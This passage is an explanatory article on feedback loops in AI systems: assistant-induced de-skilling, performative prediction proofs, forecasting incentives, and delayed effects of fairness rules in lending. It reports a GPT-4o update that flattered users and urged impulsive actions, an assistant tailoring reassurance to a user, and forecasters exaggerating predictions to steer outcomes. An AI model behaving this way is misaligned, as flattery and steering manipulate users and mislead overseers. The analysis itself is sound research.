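# How AI systems can follow every rule and still cause harm through feedback loops

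## How every step can pass while the outcome gets worse

A feedback loop is a cycle in which an AI system's outputs change its users, the population it judges or the data it learns from, and those changes then alter its later outputs or their effects. Such loops can arise in credit scoring, chatbots and the recommender systems that pick posts and videos for a feed. They are hard to test for because developers mostly check a system one output at a time. Such checks can catch a false statement or a dangerous instruction, but they are much less likely to detect a decline that builds up over fifty acceptable answers.

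Suppose a junior analyst brings every spreadsheet problem to a chatbot. The chatbot's formulas are correct, its explanations are clear, and the work goes out on time. A reviewer could read every exchange and find nothing to object to, yet after a year the analyst can no longer build the same spreadsheets alone.

A *per-step rule* is a requirement that someone can check on one output or decision at a time, such as "say nothing false". The *state* is whatever the outputs can change and the next step inherits. Here it is the analyst's skill, but elsewhere it may be a person's beliefs or a training set. The *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and outputs over time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, and notes that a chat log records only part of a trajectory because it leaves out how the user interpreted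 the replies and what else was happening in the user's life. The *baseline* is what would have happened without the system, or with a different one, and *harm* is an outcome worse than the baseline.

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or validate the user whether or not that is warranted. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call any reply sycophantic if it affirms the user's framing when the evidence is weak or the proposed action could do harm. Such a reply can contain no false sentences and so comply with a rule against falsehood. Li and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, but over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and tailors its reassurance to them.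 They offer this as a scenario to investigate and make no claim about how often it happens.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a person initially succeeds at 80% of tasks alone and 95% with the assistant. Each assisted task lowers the person's unaided success rate by 2% of its current value, so after *n* assisted tasks it is 0.80 × 0.98ⁿ.

| Assisted tasks so far | Success unaided | Success with the assistant | Gain from the next answer |
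|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| 10 | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| 25 | 48% | 95% | 47 points |
| 50 | 29% | 95% | 66 points |

The last column shows what an evaluator would measure by comparing the person's work on the current task with and without the assistant's help. This per-step score more than quadruples, even though the assistant has not improved, because the state is getting worse.

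Summed over the fifty tasks, this evaluator would credit the assistant with about 22 extra successes. But a person who had never used the assistant, and had stayed at 80%, would have succeeded 40 times on average, compared with 47.5 with the assistant, so the true benefit is 7.5 successes. The person could have achieved the other 14.5 or so alone if their skill had stayed where it was. Both calculations are correct, but the evaluator measures against how the person would have done without each answer, while the true benefit is measured against how they would have done without ever using the assistant.

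If the assistant then becomes unavailable, the person's success rate is about 50 percentage points below the 80% baseline. After fifteen tasks at that rate, the extra failures cancel out the benefit of having used the assistant, assuming practice restores none of the lost skill.

The 2% is an assumed figure, and a loss that continues at the same rate forever is also pessimistic, since the decline in a real skill may level off and people can learn from reading good answers. Experiments do support the direction of the effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people did worse on their own after getting help from AI.

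The decline in the table counts as harm only if the person needs or wants the skill. Someone who will always have the assistant, and who never cared about doing the task alone, has moved from 80% to 95% and lost nothing they value. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, accepts reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is a user who asks for a piece of code and may have no wish to learn how to write it. The case is different if the user has said they want to improve, or if the person is a trainee doctor, who is there to acquire the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, defines de-skilling as the atrophy of a skill the learner once had, through sustained disuse brought on by AI, and notes that each act of delegation may be reasonable and even efficient. Li and colleagues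 likewise require anyone making a claim about trajectories to name the adverse outcome, because plenty of good advice also changes people.

### Broken rules, running totals and loops

One problem often mistaken for a feedback loop is a system breaking a rule without anybody noticing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

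The company's Model Spec, its statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update broke a stated rule. A test for that rule would have had a fair chance of catching the sycophancy in single replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem partly to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback, and training a model on users' approval can become part of a feedback loop. But a missing test is enough to explain why the fault went unnoticed.

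Checking only the first reply also misses violations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which scores chatbots against a list of design requirements, continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges each. In 45.9% of the cases where the first reply met the requirement, the model violated it within those three exchanges. Reading the later replies is enough to find these violations, because each one is visible in a single reply.

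The other pattern that resembles a feedback loop is a set of small harms that merely add up. The worked example fits this pattern as long as the person hands over every task, however much their skill falls. Each task lowers their skill by 2%, but this changes only the evaluator's score, not the assistant's answers or the damage the next answer does. Cutting the number of assisted tasks would limit the loss, and the mechanism needs no further explanation.

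A true loop appears once the person's reliance responds to the widening gap. The analyst notices that the chatbot's spreadsheets are better and hands over more of them. With less practice the analyst gets worse, which makes the chatbot look better still. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turned this into mathematics. They track a learner's skill θ, from 0 to 1, and the share *p* of tasks that the learner delegates:

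$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

A dot marks a rate of change. In the top equation, practice on the tasks the learner keeps raises skill, and delegation lowers it with a strength set by Δ. In the bottom equation, (1−θ)² is the learner's expected loss when working alone and (1−θₐ)² is the AI's, where θₐ is the AI's skill. Reliance therefore grows exactly when the AI does the task better than the learner would alone, at a speed set by κ, so each increase in delegation looks justified by the results at that moment.

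If *p* never changes, skill settles at (1−p)/(1−p+Δp) from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. With Δ = 2 and half the tasks delegated, skill settles at one third, whereas a learner with no AI reaches full skill. Disuse alone can therefore do a lot of damage, even without a feedback loop.

Huang and Vishnoi prove that once *p* responds to performance, the system has two stable end points, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and total delegation. A boundary curve separates the starting positions that lead to each, so two learners who begin almost alike can finish at opposite ends. A more capable AI moves the boundary, so more learners lose the skill.

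Huang and Vishnoi also prove that any learner who starts out less skilled than the AI will, after some point, perform worse with it than they would have without it, even if it helped at first. This result depends heavily on the model's baseline, in which every learner without AI practises towards perfection and so eventually overtakes an imperfect AI. If people could never overtake the AI, the proof gives no reason to expect worse performance while the AI stays available, though they may still lose the skill. Huang and Vishnoi intend the equations to describe qualitative behaviour and did not fit them to real learners.

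The remedy depends on the cause. If a test missed a violation, it needs to be improved, and if small harms are adding up, exposure needs to be reduced. In a loop, it is also possible to intervene in the link between how well the AI performs and how much the person hands over to it. Some per-step rules might do this, such as requiring the learner to attempt each task before seeing an answer.

### Three states and four questions

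Research on these loops mostly concerns three kinds of state: *beliefs*, *dependence* and *data*. Beliefs here include what a person wants or approves of. Dependence is reliance that has grown until people can't easily do without the system, sometimes because they have lost skills. Data means the records a system learns from or uses to judge people, such as a training set or a group's credit scores.

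Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model that predicts a visitor will like a video. The platform therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click. The click then looks like evidence for the prediction. In their traffic example, a forecast of an empty road attracts drivers, who fill it. Feedback can make a prediction fail as well as come true, and neither result is harmful in itself.

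To establish harm of the kind in this section's title, a study has to answer four questions:

1. Did every step pass a stated rule?
2. Did the system change the state?
3. Did the change feed back into later outputs or their effects?
4. Was the result worse than a stated baseline?

Most evidence answers only some of these questions. The GPT-4o update fails the test at question 1. The worked example gets as far as question 2 but has no feedback, because its habit of delegation is fixed. Huang and Vishnoi's learner in the low-skill region meets all four conditions, but only in a mathematical model.

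Question 4 tends to be the hardest when real people are involved. Li and colleagues mention a user who grows more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Seeing use and isolation rise together isn't enough to tell which. Short studies also don't help much with outcomes that take time to appear. Anderson and colleagues argue that single-session tests give little signal about regret, entrenched beliefs or gradual over-reliance.

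### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than AI. Its best-known form comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton, whose *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes a solvent bank that fails in 1932 because depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little other way to find a job. The unionists then cited the strikebreaking as proof, an instance of what Merton calls a "reign of error". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) tightens the concept by requiring that a different belief would have produced a different outcome, which is another form of the baseline question. It also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the result for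 confirmation. An evaluator makes a similar mistake by reading the rising gain in the worked example as proof that the assistant is becoming more useful. The cases differ in that Merton's prophecy begins with a false belief, whereas the assistant's answers can all be true.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024; published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025), contrasts two ways AI could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. On the "decisive" route, a very powerful AI causes one abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions weaken economic and political systems, partly by amplifying one another through feedback, until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor. The paper supports the accumulative hypothesis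 with a thought experiment set in 2040, which shows how such a collapse could happen but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Many of the scenario's elements, including identity theft, fabricated propaganda and engineered pathogens, would also break almost any rule applied to individual steps. The accumulative hypothesis therefore covers more than harm through acceptable steps, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

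## Proofs about predictions that change what they predict

In the 1920s the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy, because people would act on any forecast with enough authority behind it and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon replied in 1954. Suppose that publishing a forecast between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome between 0 and 1. If a plot of the outcome against the forecast has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and there the forecast equals the outcome it causes. A public forecast can therefore come true even though people react to it, but the outcome may still be a bad one.

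Machine learning researchers mostly continued to assume that a model has no effect on its data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped that assumption in the paper that founded the field of *performative prediction*, which studies predictions that change the data they are about. An obvious rule to apply at each step is that a predictor's forecasts should fit the data. A model that influences the data can satisfy that rule in ways nobody intended.

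### From a model to the data it causes

Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a bank that predicts who will default. An applicant with a high predicted risk gets a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that arise once the bank uses that model. The function D, which they call the distribution map, is the central device of the theory, and "data map" will do as a shorter name. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on one record z. *Performative risk* is then the model's average error on the data that its own use brings about:

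$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the idealised version, they repeatedly pick whichever model fits best the data that the last model caused:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A *stable point* is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

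The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk of all:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The last two formulas look almost the same, but they evaluate candidate models on different data. The first evaluates every candidate on the data that the current model caused, which stay fixed during the search. The second evaluates each candidate on the data that the candidate itself would cause.

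### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of X without feedback and ε is the strength of the feedback. The model's loss is the squared error.

Heads could stand for repaying a loan, with X = +1 for applicants with a steady income and X = −1 for those without. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a bank that starts with the same forecast for everybody (θ = 0) and keeps retraining gets θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at μ/(1−ε) = 0.25. The optimum is μ/(1−2ε), or 0.333.

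| Model | θ | Forecast for steady earners | Their actual repayment rate | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for all | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimum | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

For applicants without a steady income, subtract each percentage from 100.

The optimum has lower error than the stable model, even though its forecasts are off by 6.7 percentage points for everyone and the stable model predicts each person's probability of repayment exactly. Squared error combines the error from the gap between the forecast and the true probability with the error from the randomness of the outcome. Exaggerating the forecast adds 0.0044 to the first part. But it also pushes the probability of repayment further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict and reduces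 the second part by 0.0086.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of reducing error with an identity, in which φ is the model currently in use and Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\varphi))+\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\varphi))\big]$$

They call reducing the first term *learning* and reducing the bracket *steering*. On data collected while the stable model is in use, the optimum has an error of 0.1944, worse than the stable model's 0.1875. Steering then lowers the optimum's error by 0.0111, to 0.1833. The optimum's whole advantage therefore comes from steering, but a reviewer who saw only the lower final error could easily mistake this advantage for better knowledge of the applicants.

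The stable model also harms applicants without a steady income. If all applicants received the same forecast, 30% of this group would repay, but under the stable model only 25% do. The model still satisfies a rule that forecasts must match outcomes, because its forecast for the group is also 25%. The group's repayment rate has changed, the change has fed into each retraining, and the group is worse off than with identical forecasts. The example therefore meets all four conditions for harm through a loop, at least for this group. The repayment rate of steady earners rises by the same five percentage points, so whether the population as a whole is worse off depends on how one weighs the two groups.

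### When retraining settles down

Retraining reaches a stable point in the coin example because the feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity of the data map, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. They measure the movement by earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another.
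- β, the smoothness of the loss, limits how fast its slope changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is a minimum curvature. The loss must rise at least as steeply as a parabola of that curvature on either side of its lowest point.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point from any starting model. Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most that ratio. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.2, and the distance shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002.

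If any one of these conditions is dropped, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose a traffic service forecasts how busy a road will be. A forecast of ½ or more sends every driver elsewhere and leaves the road empty, while a lower forecast fills it. Because the data jump when the forecast crosses ½, no value of ε is large enough to bound their sensitivity to the forecast. Retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists.

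Curvature matters because a loss that is a straight line in θ has its lowest point at one end of the allowed range, and a tiny change in the data can tilt the line the other way, moving that point to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining jumps between −1 and 1 however weak the feedback is. Without smoothness, a small change in the data can also move the best model a long way.

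These conditions rule out most modern neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to relax the conditions. One replaces the condition on parameters with a condition on the model's outputs, which neural networks satisfy much more easily. Another drops convexity but gives only approximate stability, where the slope of the loss on the model's own data is small but may not be zero. Researchers have also extended the theory to several firms whose models affect the same population, where retraining can become chaotic, and to generative models trained on their own output.

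### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every optimum, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When this bound is small, retraining until the model stops changing produces a model close to an optimum. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that L_z is often so large that the bound permits any distance. They prove that even with a strongly convex loss, the only stable point can be the model with the highest performative risk, and that this risk can be arbitrarily far above the minimum.

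Their proof is an example simple enough to follow by hand. The data consist of one number, z, which always equals εθ. The loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², so a large θ pays off when z is large too, but size carries a penalty. Substituting εθ for z gives

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\left(\tfrac{\gamma}{2}-\varepsilon\beta\right)\theta^2$$

Each retraining multiplies θ by εβ/γ, so θ converges to zero when ε < γ/β. But if ε is also greater than γ/(2β), zero is the worst model available.

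An example with invented values shows what a developer would observe. It sets β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, lets θ range from −10 to 10, and adds 30 to every loss to keep the numbers positive.

| Model in use (θ) | Its error | Error of the retrained model on the same data | Error once the retrained model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 21.0 |
| 6 | 21.0 | 19.9 | 24.9 |
| 4.5 | 24.9 | 24.3 | 27.2 |

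Each retrained model performs better than its predecessor on the data available at the time, so each would pass a rule of "deploy only if the new model tests better." Each deployment then increases the error. The sequence ends at an error of 30, while a model at either end of the range would have had an error of 5. This happens because retraining treats z as fixed, when shrinking θ also shrinks z.

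Nothing looks wrong at the end of this process, even when the resulting model is the worst of the options. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that stability is easy to certify by collecting data under current conditions, fitting the best model to them and checking that it does no better than the one in use. A stable model always passes this check. Finding out whether another model would have done better requires deploying it or knowing how the data would change in response. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement.

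Stricter tests of the same data don't help. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% chance turn out positive, and likewise for other probabilities. Multicalibration requires this within subgroups too. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that when forecasts affect outcomes but not people's features, a predictor can pass every such test that uses the features and the forecast and still have the highest possible performative risk.

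Instead of retraining blindly, Miller and colleagues propose estimating the data map first, then choosing the model that would do best after deployment. For some families of data maps, the performative risk is convex no matter how strong the feedback is, which makes the search for that model tractable. The method finds models with lower performative risk, but as the coin example shows, a developer who follows it may be choosing a model because it steers people.

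### The best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, treat that steering as the problem. They are partly concerned with proposals for an "oracle AI", a system that only makes forecasts, which some researchers regard as a safer design. Developers could train one with a *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, which grades forecasts so that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating its true belief. This guarantee depends on the forecast having no effect on the event.

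When a forecast affects the outcome, it counts as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen after announcing it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast doesn't get the best score, even where the world dampens the forecast's influence. Such situations are also typical. If the link between forecast and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is honest is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

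For squared error and two outcomes, the dishonesty is at most the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. The coin example reaches this limit, because an influence of 0.2 times the optimal forecast's distance of 33.3 points equals its 6.7-point exaggeration. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10 and was below 0.08 in half of the cases. These were toy worlds with linear responses, so the numbers are only a rough guide to other settings.

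When there are two outcomes and the prediction's influence has a known limit, a better scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability being predicted. A human forecaster might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

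Oesterheld and colleagues therefore view stable points more favourably. If training holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast, as retraining does, any forecast it settles on is honest. They disagree with Miller and colleagues more about the goal than about the mathematics. For someone acting on a forecast, a true 75% is more useful than an exaggerated 83.3%, even if the exaggeration lowers the average error.

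Several forecasts can be honest and still lead to very different outcomes. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. There are three honest forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. With the example's response curve, retraining from a forecast of 59% leads down to 10%, and retraining from 61% leads up to 90%. Both end points have an expected squared error of 0.09, so neither honesty nor accuracy gives any reason to prefer the one where the bank probably survives.

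### Loops with memory

So far the data have depended only on the model in use now, as though people forgot the previous one the moment it was replaced. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next data depend on the previous data as well. In place of D(θ) they use a transition map, which takes the current model and the current state of the population and returns the next state:

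$$Q_t=\mathrm{Tr}(\theta_t,\,Q_{t-1})$$

Stability now requires both that the population has stopped changing under the model and that the model is the best fit to that population. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to such a stable population and model under conditions like those of the original theorem, now with a limit on the combined influence of the model and the past data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the suitable measure of a model is then its *long-term performative risk*, which is its average error once it has been in use long enough for the population to settle.

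In one simple kind of memory, only a fraction of people respond in each round. Suppose a tenth of the loan applicants do, and the bank switches from identical forecasts to the optimum. Repayment among steady earners will eventually rise from 70% to 76.7%, but after one round it will be only 70.7%. A test that stopped then would measure a tenth of the full effect, and one that ran for ten rounds would measure about 65% of it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that drivers take hours to react to a navigation system and that borrowers possibly take years to react to a lending model.

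More complicated memory can make the final state depend on the starting point, as it does for Huang and Vishnoi's learners, who end up with either full skill or none. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models, as they might on a recommendation platform. A sequence of models is then stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower error on the data that arose. However, the deployed sequence caused that data, and a different model might have led people to behave differently.

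### How far a firm can steer people

How much any of this matters in practice depends on the strength of the feedback. If ε is zero, the coin's stable point and optimum coincide at 0.2, and a firm can only learn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called *performative power*, which captures how far a firm could move people by changing its algorithm:

$$P=\sup_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big)\big]$$

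F is the set of changes the firm could make, and U is the set of people affected. For each person u, z(u) is their current data and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm made change f. The formula averages the difference between the two over everyone in U, then takes the largest average that any change in F could produce. The investigator chooses what to measure, such as clicks, purchases or wellbeing.

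Under suitable conditions, performative power limits how much a firm can reduce its prediction error by steering people. In a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most performative power and personalised predictions increase it, while two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have none. Researchers can estimate performative power without knowing why people respond as they do. An experiment that tests any one change gives a lower bound, provided people don't influence one another.

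Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran such an experiment on online search in 2024, using a browser extension to test how a result's position affects clicks. They found that consistently ranking the top result lower could change its traffic by as much as 66%. To show what this could mean for a whole business, they imagine a shopping site that gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two. Allowing for a smaller effect in second place, Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66). Because they assumed every number except the 66%, the 30% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real site.

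The experiment is good evidence that a ranking system can change what people do. It did not test whether those clicks altered later rankings or left anybody worse off.

### What the proofs leave out

The theorems take a data map as given, but in practice it is usually unknown. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records one from real deployments. Deploying a model reveals only the data that model causes, and trying many models on real people would be slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments therefore combine a real dataset with an invented rule for how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues used a public credit dataset and assumed that applicants alter their details to look safer, with a penalty that grows with the square of the change. Such experiments test the algorithms but don't show how strongly real borrowers react.

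If a model always gives the same forecast to people with the same features, an analyst may be unable to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features, even with a long log from that system. Varying some forecasts at random solves this. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses deliberate variation. It derives confidence intervals for repeatedly retrained models with a method that needs extra data from slightly altered versions of the policy, such as slightly different prices in different local markets.

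The theory also doesn't cover effects that don't appear in the data map. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which classifying people creates and changes the categories. A fixed list of features and outcomes can't represent this effect well.

Performative risk measures the predictor's error. It leaves out people's welfare unless somebody writes it into the loss, which is the more serious omission for judging harm. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. When the help works, students with a low predicted chance graduate, which makes the forecast look less accurate. Elections raise the opposite worry. A forecast of a landslide may keep voters at home, and a forecaster could in principle model that reaction to improve accuracy. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against this because they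 think an election forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters. Anyone who cares about the student or the voter has to measure their outcomes separately, as researchers on fairness in lending do when they track how a loan decision affects the applicant's later credit score.

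## Proofs about fairness rules and what happens to people afterwards

A bank can treat two groups of applicants equally by a stated measure and still leave one of them with worse credit than before, because defaulting on a loan lowers a borrower's credit score. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when this happens in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. Most earlier research had judged fairness rules on a fixed dataset and assumed that a rule designed to protect a group would also serve it later. The *delayed impact* of a decision is the change it causes in a person's or group's later situation, measured here by a group's average credit score.

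### Two fairness rules and the outcome curve

The model has two groups, A and B, and A is disadvantaged. People with score *x* repay a loan with probability ρ(x), whichever group they belong to. The bank lends to applicants who score above a threshold, which can differ between the groups. It maximizes profit, either with no fairness constraint or under one of two rules. Under *equal selection rates* (demographic parity), the same share of each group gets a loan. Under *equal true positive rates* (equality of opportunity), the same share of the people in each group who would repay gets one.

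In the paper's credit-score experiment, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The expected change for a borrower is therefore

$$\Delta(x)=75\,\rho(x)-150\,(1-\rho(x))=225\,\rho(x)-150$$

which is positive only if the borrower repays with a probability above two thirds. The change in group A's mean score is

$$\Delta\mu_A=\sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\tau_A(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

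where π_A(x) is the share of the group with score *x* and τ_A(x) is the fraction of those people who get a loan. Everyone else's score stays the same.

Suppose group A has 100 people, of whom 20 repay with probability 0.9, 30 with probability 0.6 and 50 with probability 0.4. A loan changes their scores on average by +52.5, −15 and −60 points, respectively.

| Loans, best applicants first | Change in the group's mean score |
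|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 50 | +6 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 80 | −12 |
| 100 | −24 |

Plotting the second column against the first gives the *outcome curve*. The best applicants get loans first, so no loan does more good than the one before it, and the curve bends downwards. Liu and colleagues say that a policy causes *active harm* if it lowers the group's mean score, which happens here beyond 60 loans. It causes *relative harm* if the group does worse than it would if the bank simply maximised profit.

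### How equal treatment can lower scores

Now suppose that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. The bank breaks even on applicants who repay with probability 0.8, so left to itself it lends to the best 20 people in group A. In group B, 80 of every 100 people repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.4, so the bank lends to 80. If group A makes up 18% of the population, the most profitable policies are these:

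| Rule | Loans per 100 people in A | Loans per 100 people in B | Change in A's mean | Change in B's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | +10.5 | +42 |
| Equal true positive rates | 50 | 57 | +6 | +30 |
| Equal selection rates | 80 | 80 | −12 | +42 |

To equalise selection rates, the bank accepts losses on group A rather than cutting its lending to group B, because B is so much larger that keeping B's loans earns the bank more. If A were more than a third of the population, the same rule would lead the bank to lend to 20% of each group, and A's mean would rise by 10.5 points.

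Liu and colleagues prove more generally that equal selection rates cause active harm whenever lending to A at B's usual rate would lower A's mean score and A is a small enough share of the population. Equal true positive rates can cause active harm in a similar way. In the example, if A made up 10% of the population, that rule would lead the bank to lend to 86% of A, lowering the group's mean score by 15.6 points.

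A bank that maximises profit without any fairness rule never causes active harm, provided that every loan with a positive expected profit is also expected to raise the borrower's score (Proposition 3.1). The example satisfies this condition, because the bank expects a profit only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, while the borrower's score is expected to rise at anything above 67%. The condition is plausible because a bank loses the whole loan in a default but gains only interest from a repayment. A lender that lost only as much from a default as it earned from a repayment would not meet the condition. It would break even at 50% and lend to the middle 30 people in group A, whose scores would fall on average.

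Corollary 3.5 compares the two fairness rules when the groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's sits lower, and when the repayment probability rises linearly with the score. It applies most naturally when lending to everyone above A's mean would raise that mean. Under these conditions, for some range of population shares, equal selection rates cause active harm while equal true positive rates cause improvement. Wherever equal selection rates cause improvement, equal true positive rates do too.

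Without those conditions, the ranking can reverse. Liu and colleagues found cases where requiring equal selection rates helps but requiring equal true positive rates causes harm. If there is a lot of inequality within group A, requiring equal true positive rates can lead the bank to lend to fewer members of group A than it would with no rule.

The credit-score experiment used 301,536 scores from 2003 and compared black and white non-Hispanic Americans, weighted at 18% and 82% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection rates lowered the black group's mean score. Equal true positive rates and profit maximisation did not, and they affected that group similarly. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies caused active harm. The score distributions and default rates came from real data, but the score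 changes of 75 and 150 points and the bank's costs were modelling choices. The experiment shows that the effect can occur in realistic groups, but not that any bank's fairness policy has caused it.

### Costly rejections and inaccurate scores

These verdicts depend on the assumption that rejection does not harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues point out that a rejection does little to a credit score compared with a default, but it could do other damage, for instance if the applicant turns to a more expensive lender. If each rejection in the example does harm equivalent to losing 20 points, group A's mean changes by −5.5 with 20 loans, −4 with 50 and −16 with 80. Equal true positive rates now do better than profit maximisation, and even profit maximisation causes active harm.

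These results also depend on the bank having accurate scores. If the bank systematically underestimates how likely group A's members are to repay, it lends to too few of them, so fairness rules are more likely to help. Suppose the middle 30 people repay with probability 0.9, but the bank believes the figure is 0.6 and chooses the same policies as before. Profit maximisation still raises A's mean by 10.5 points. Equal true positive rates now raise it by 26.25 points instead of 6, and equal selection rates raise it by 8.25 instead of lowering it by 12. The same decisions can therefore help or harm A, depending on an error the bank is assumed not to know about.

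The model covers a single round of lending. The bank can satisfy a fairness rule and still change borrowers' scores in a way that is worse than the baseline, but the model doesn't feed the new scores into another lending decision. To find a feedback loop, researchers had to model what happens when the same people, or their records, come back.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services such as speech recognition, whose users may leave if the system works badly for them. The developer retrains on data from whoever remains, and at every step picks the model with the lowest average error. The expected number of users in group *k* follows

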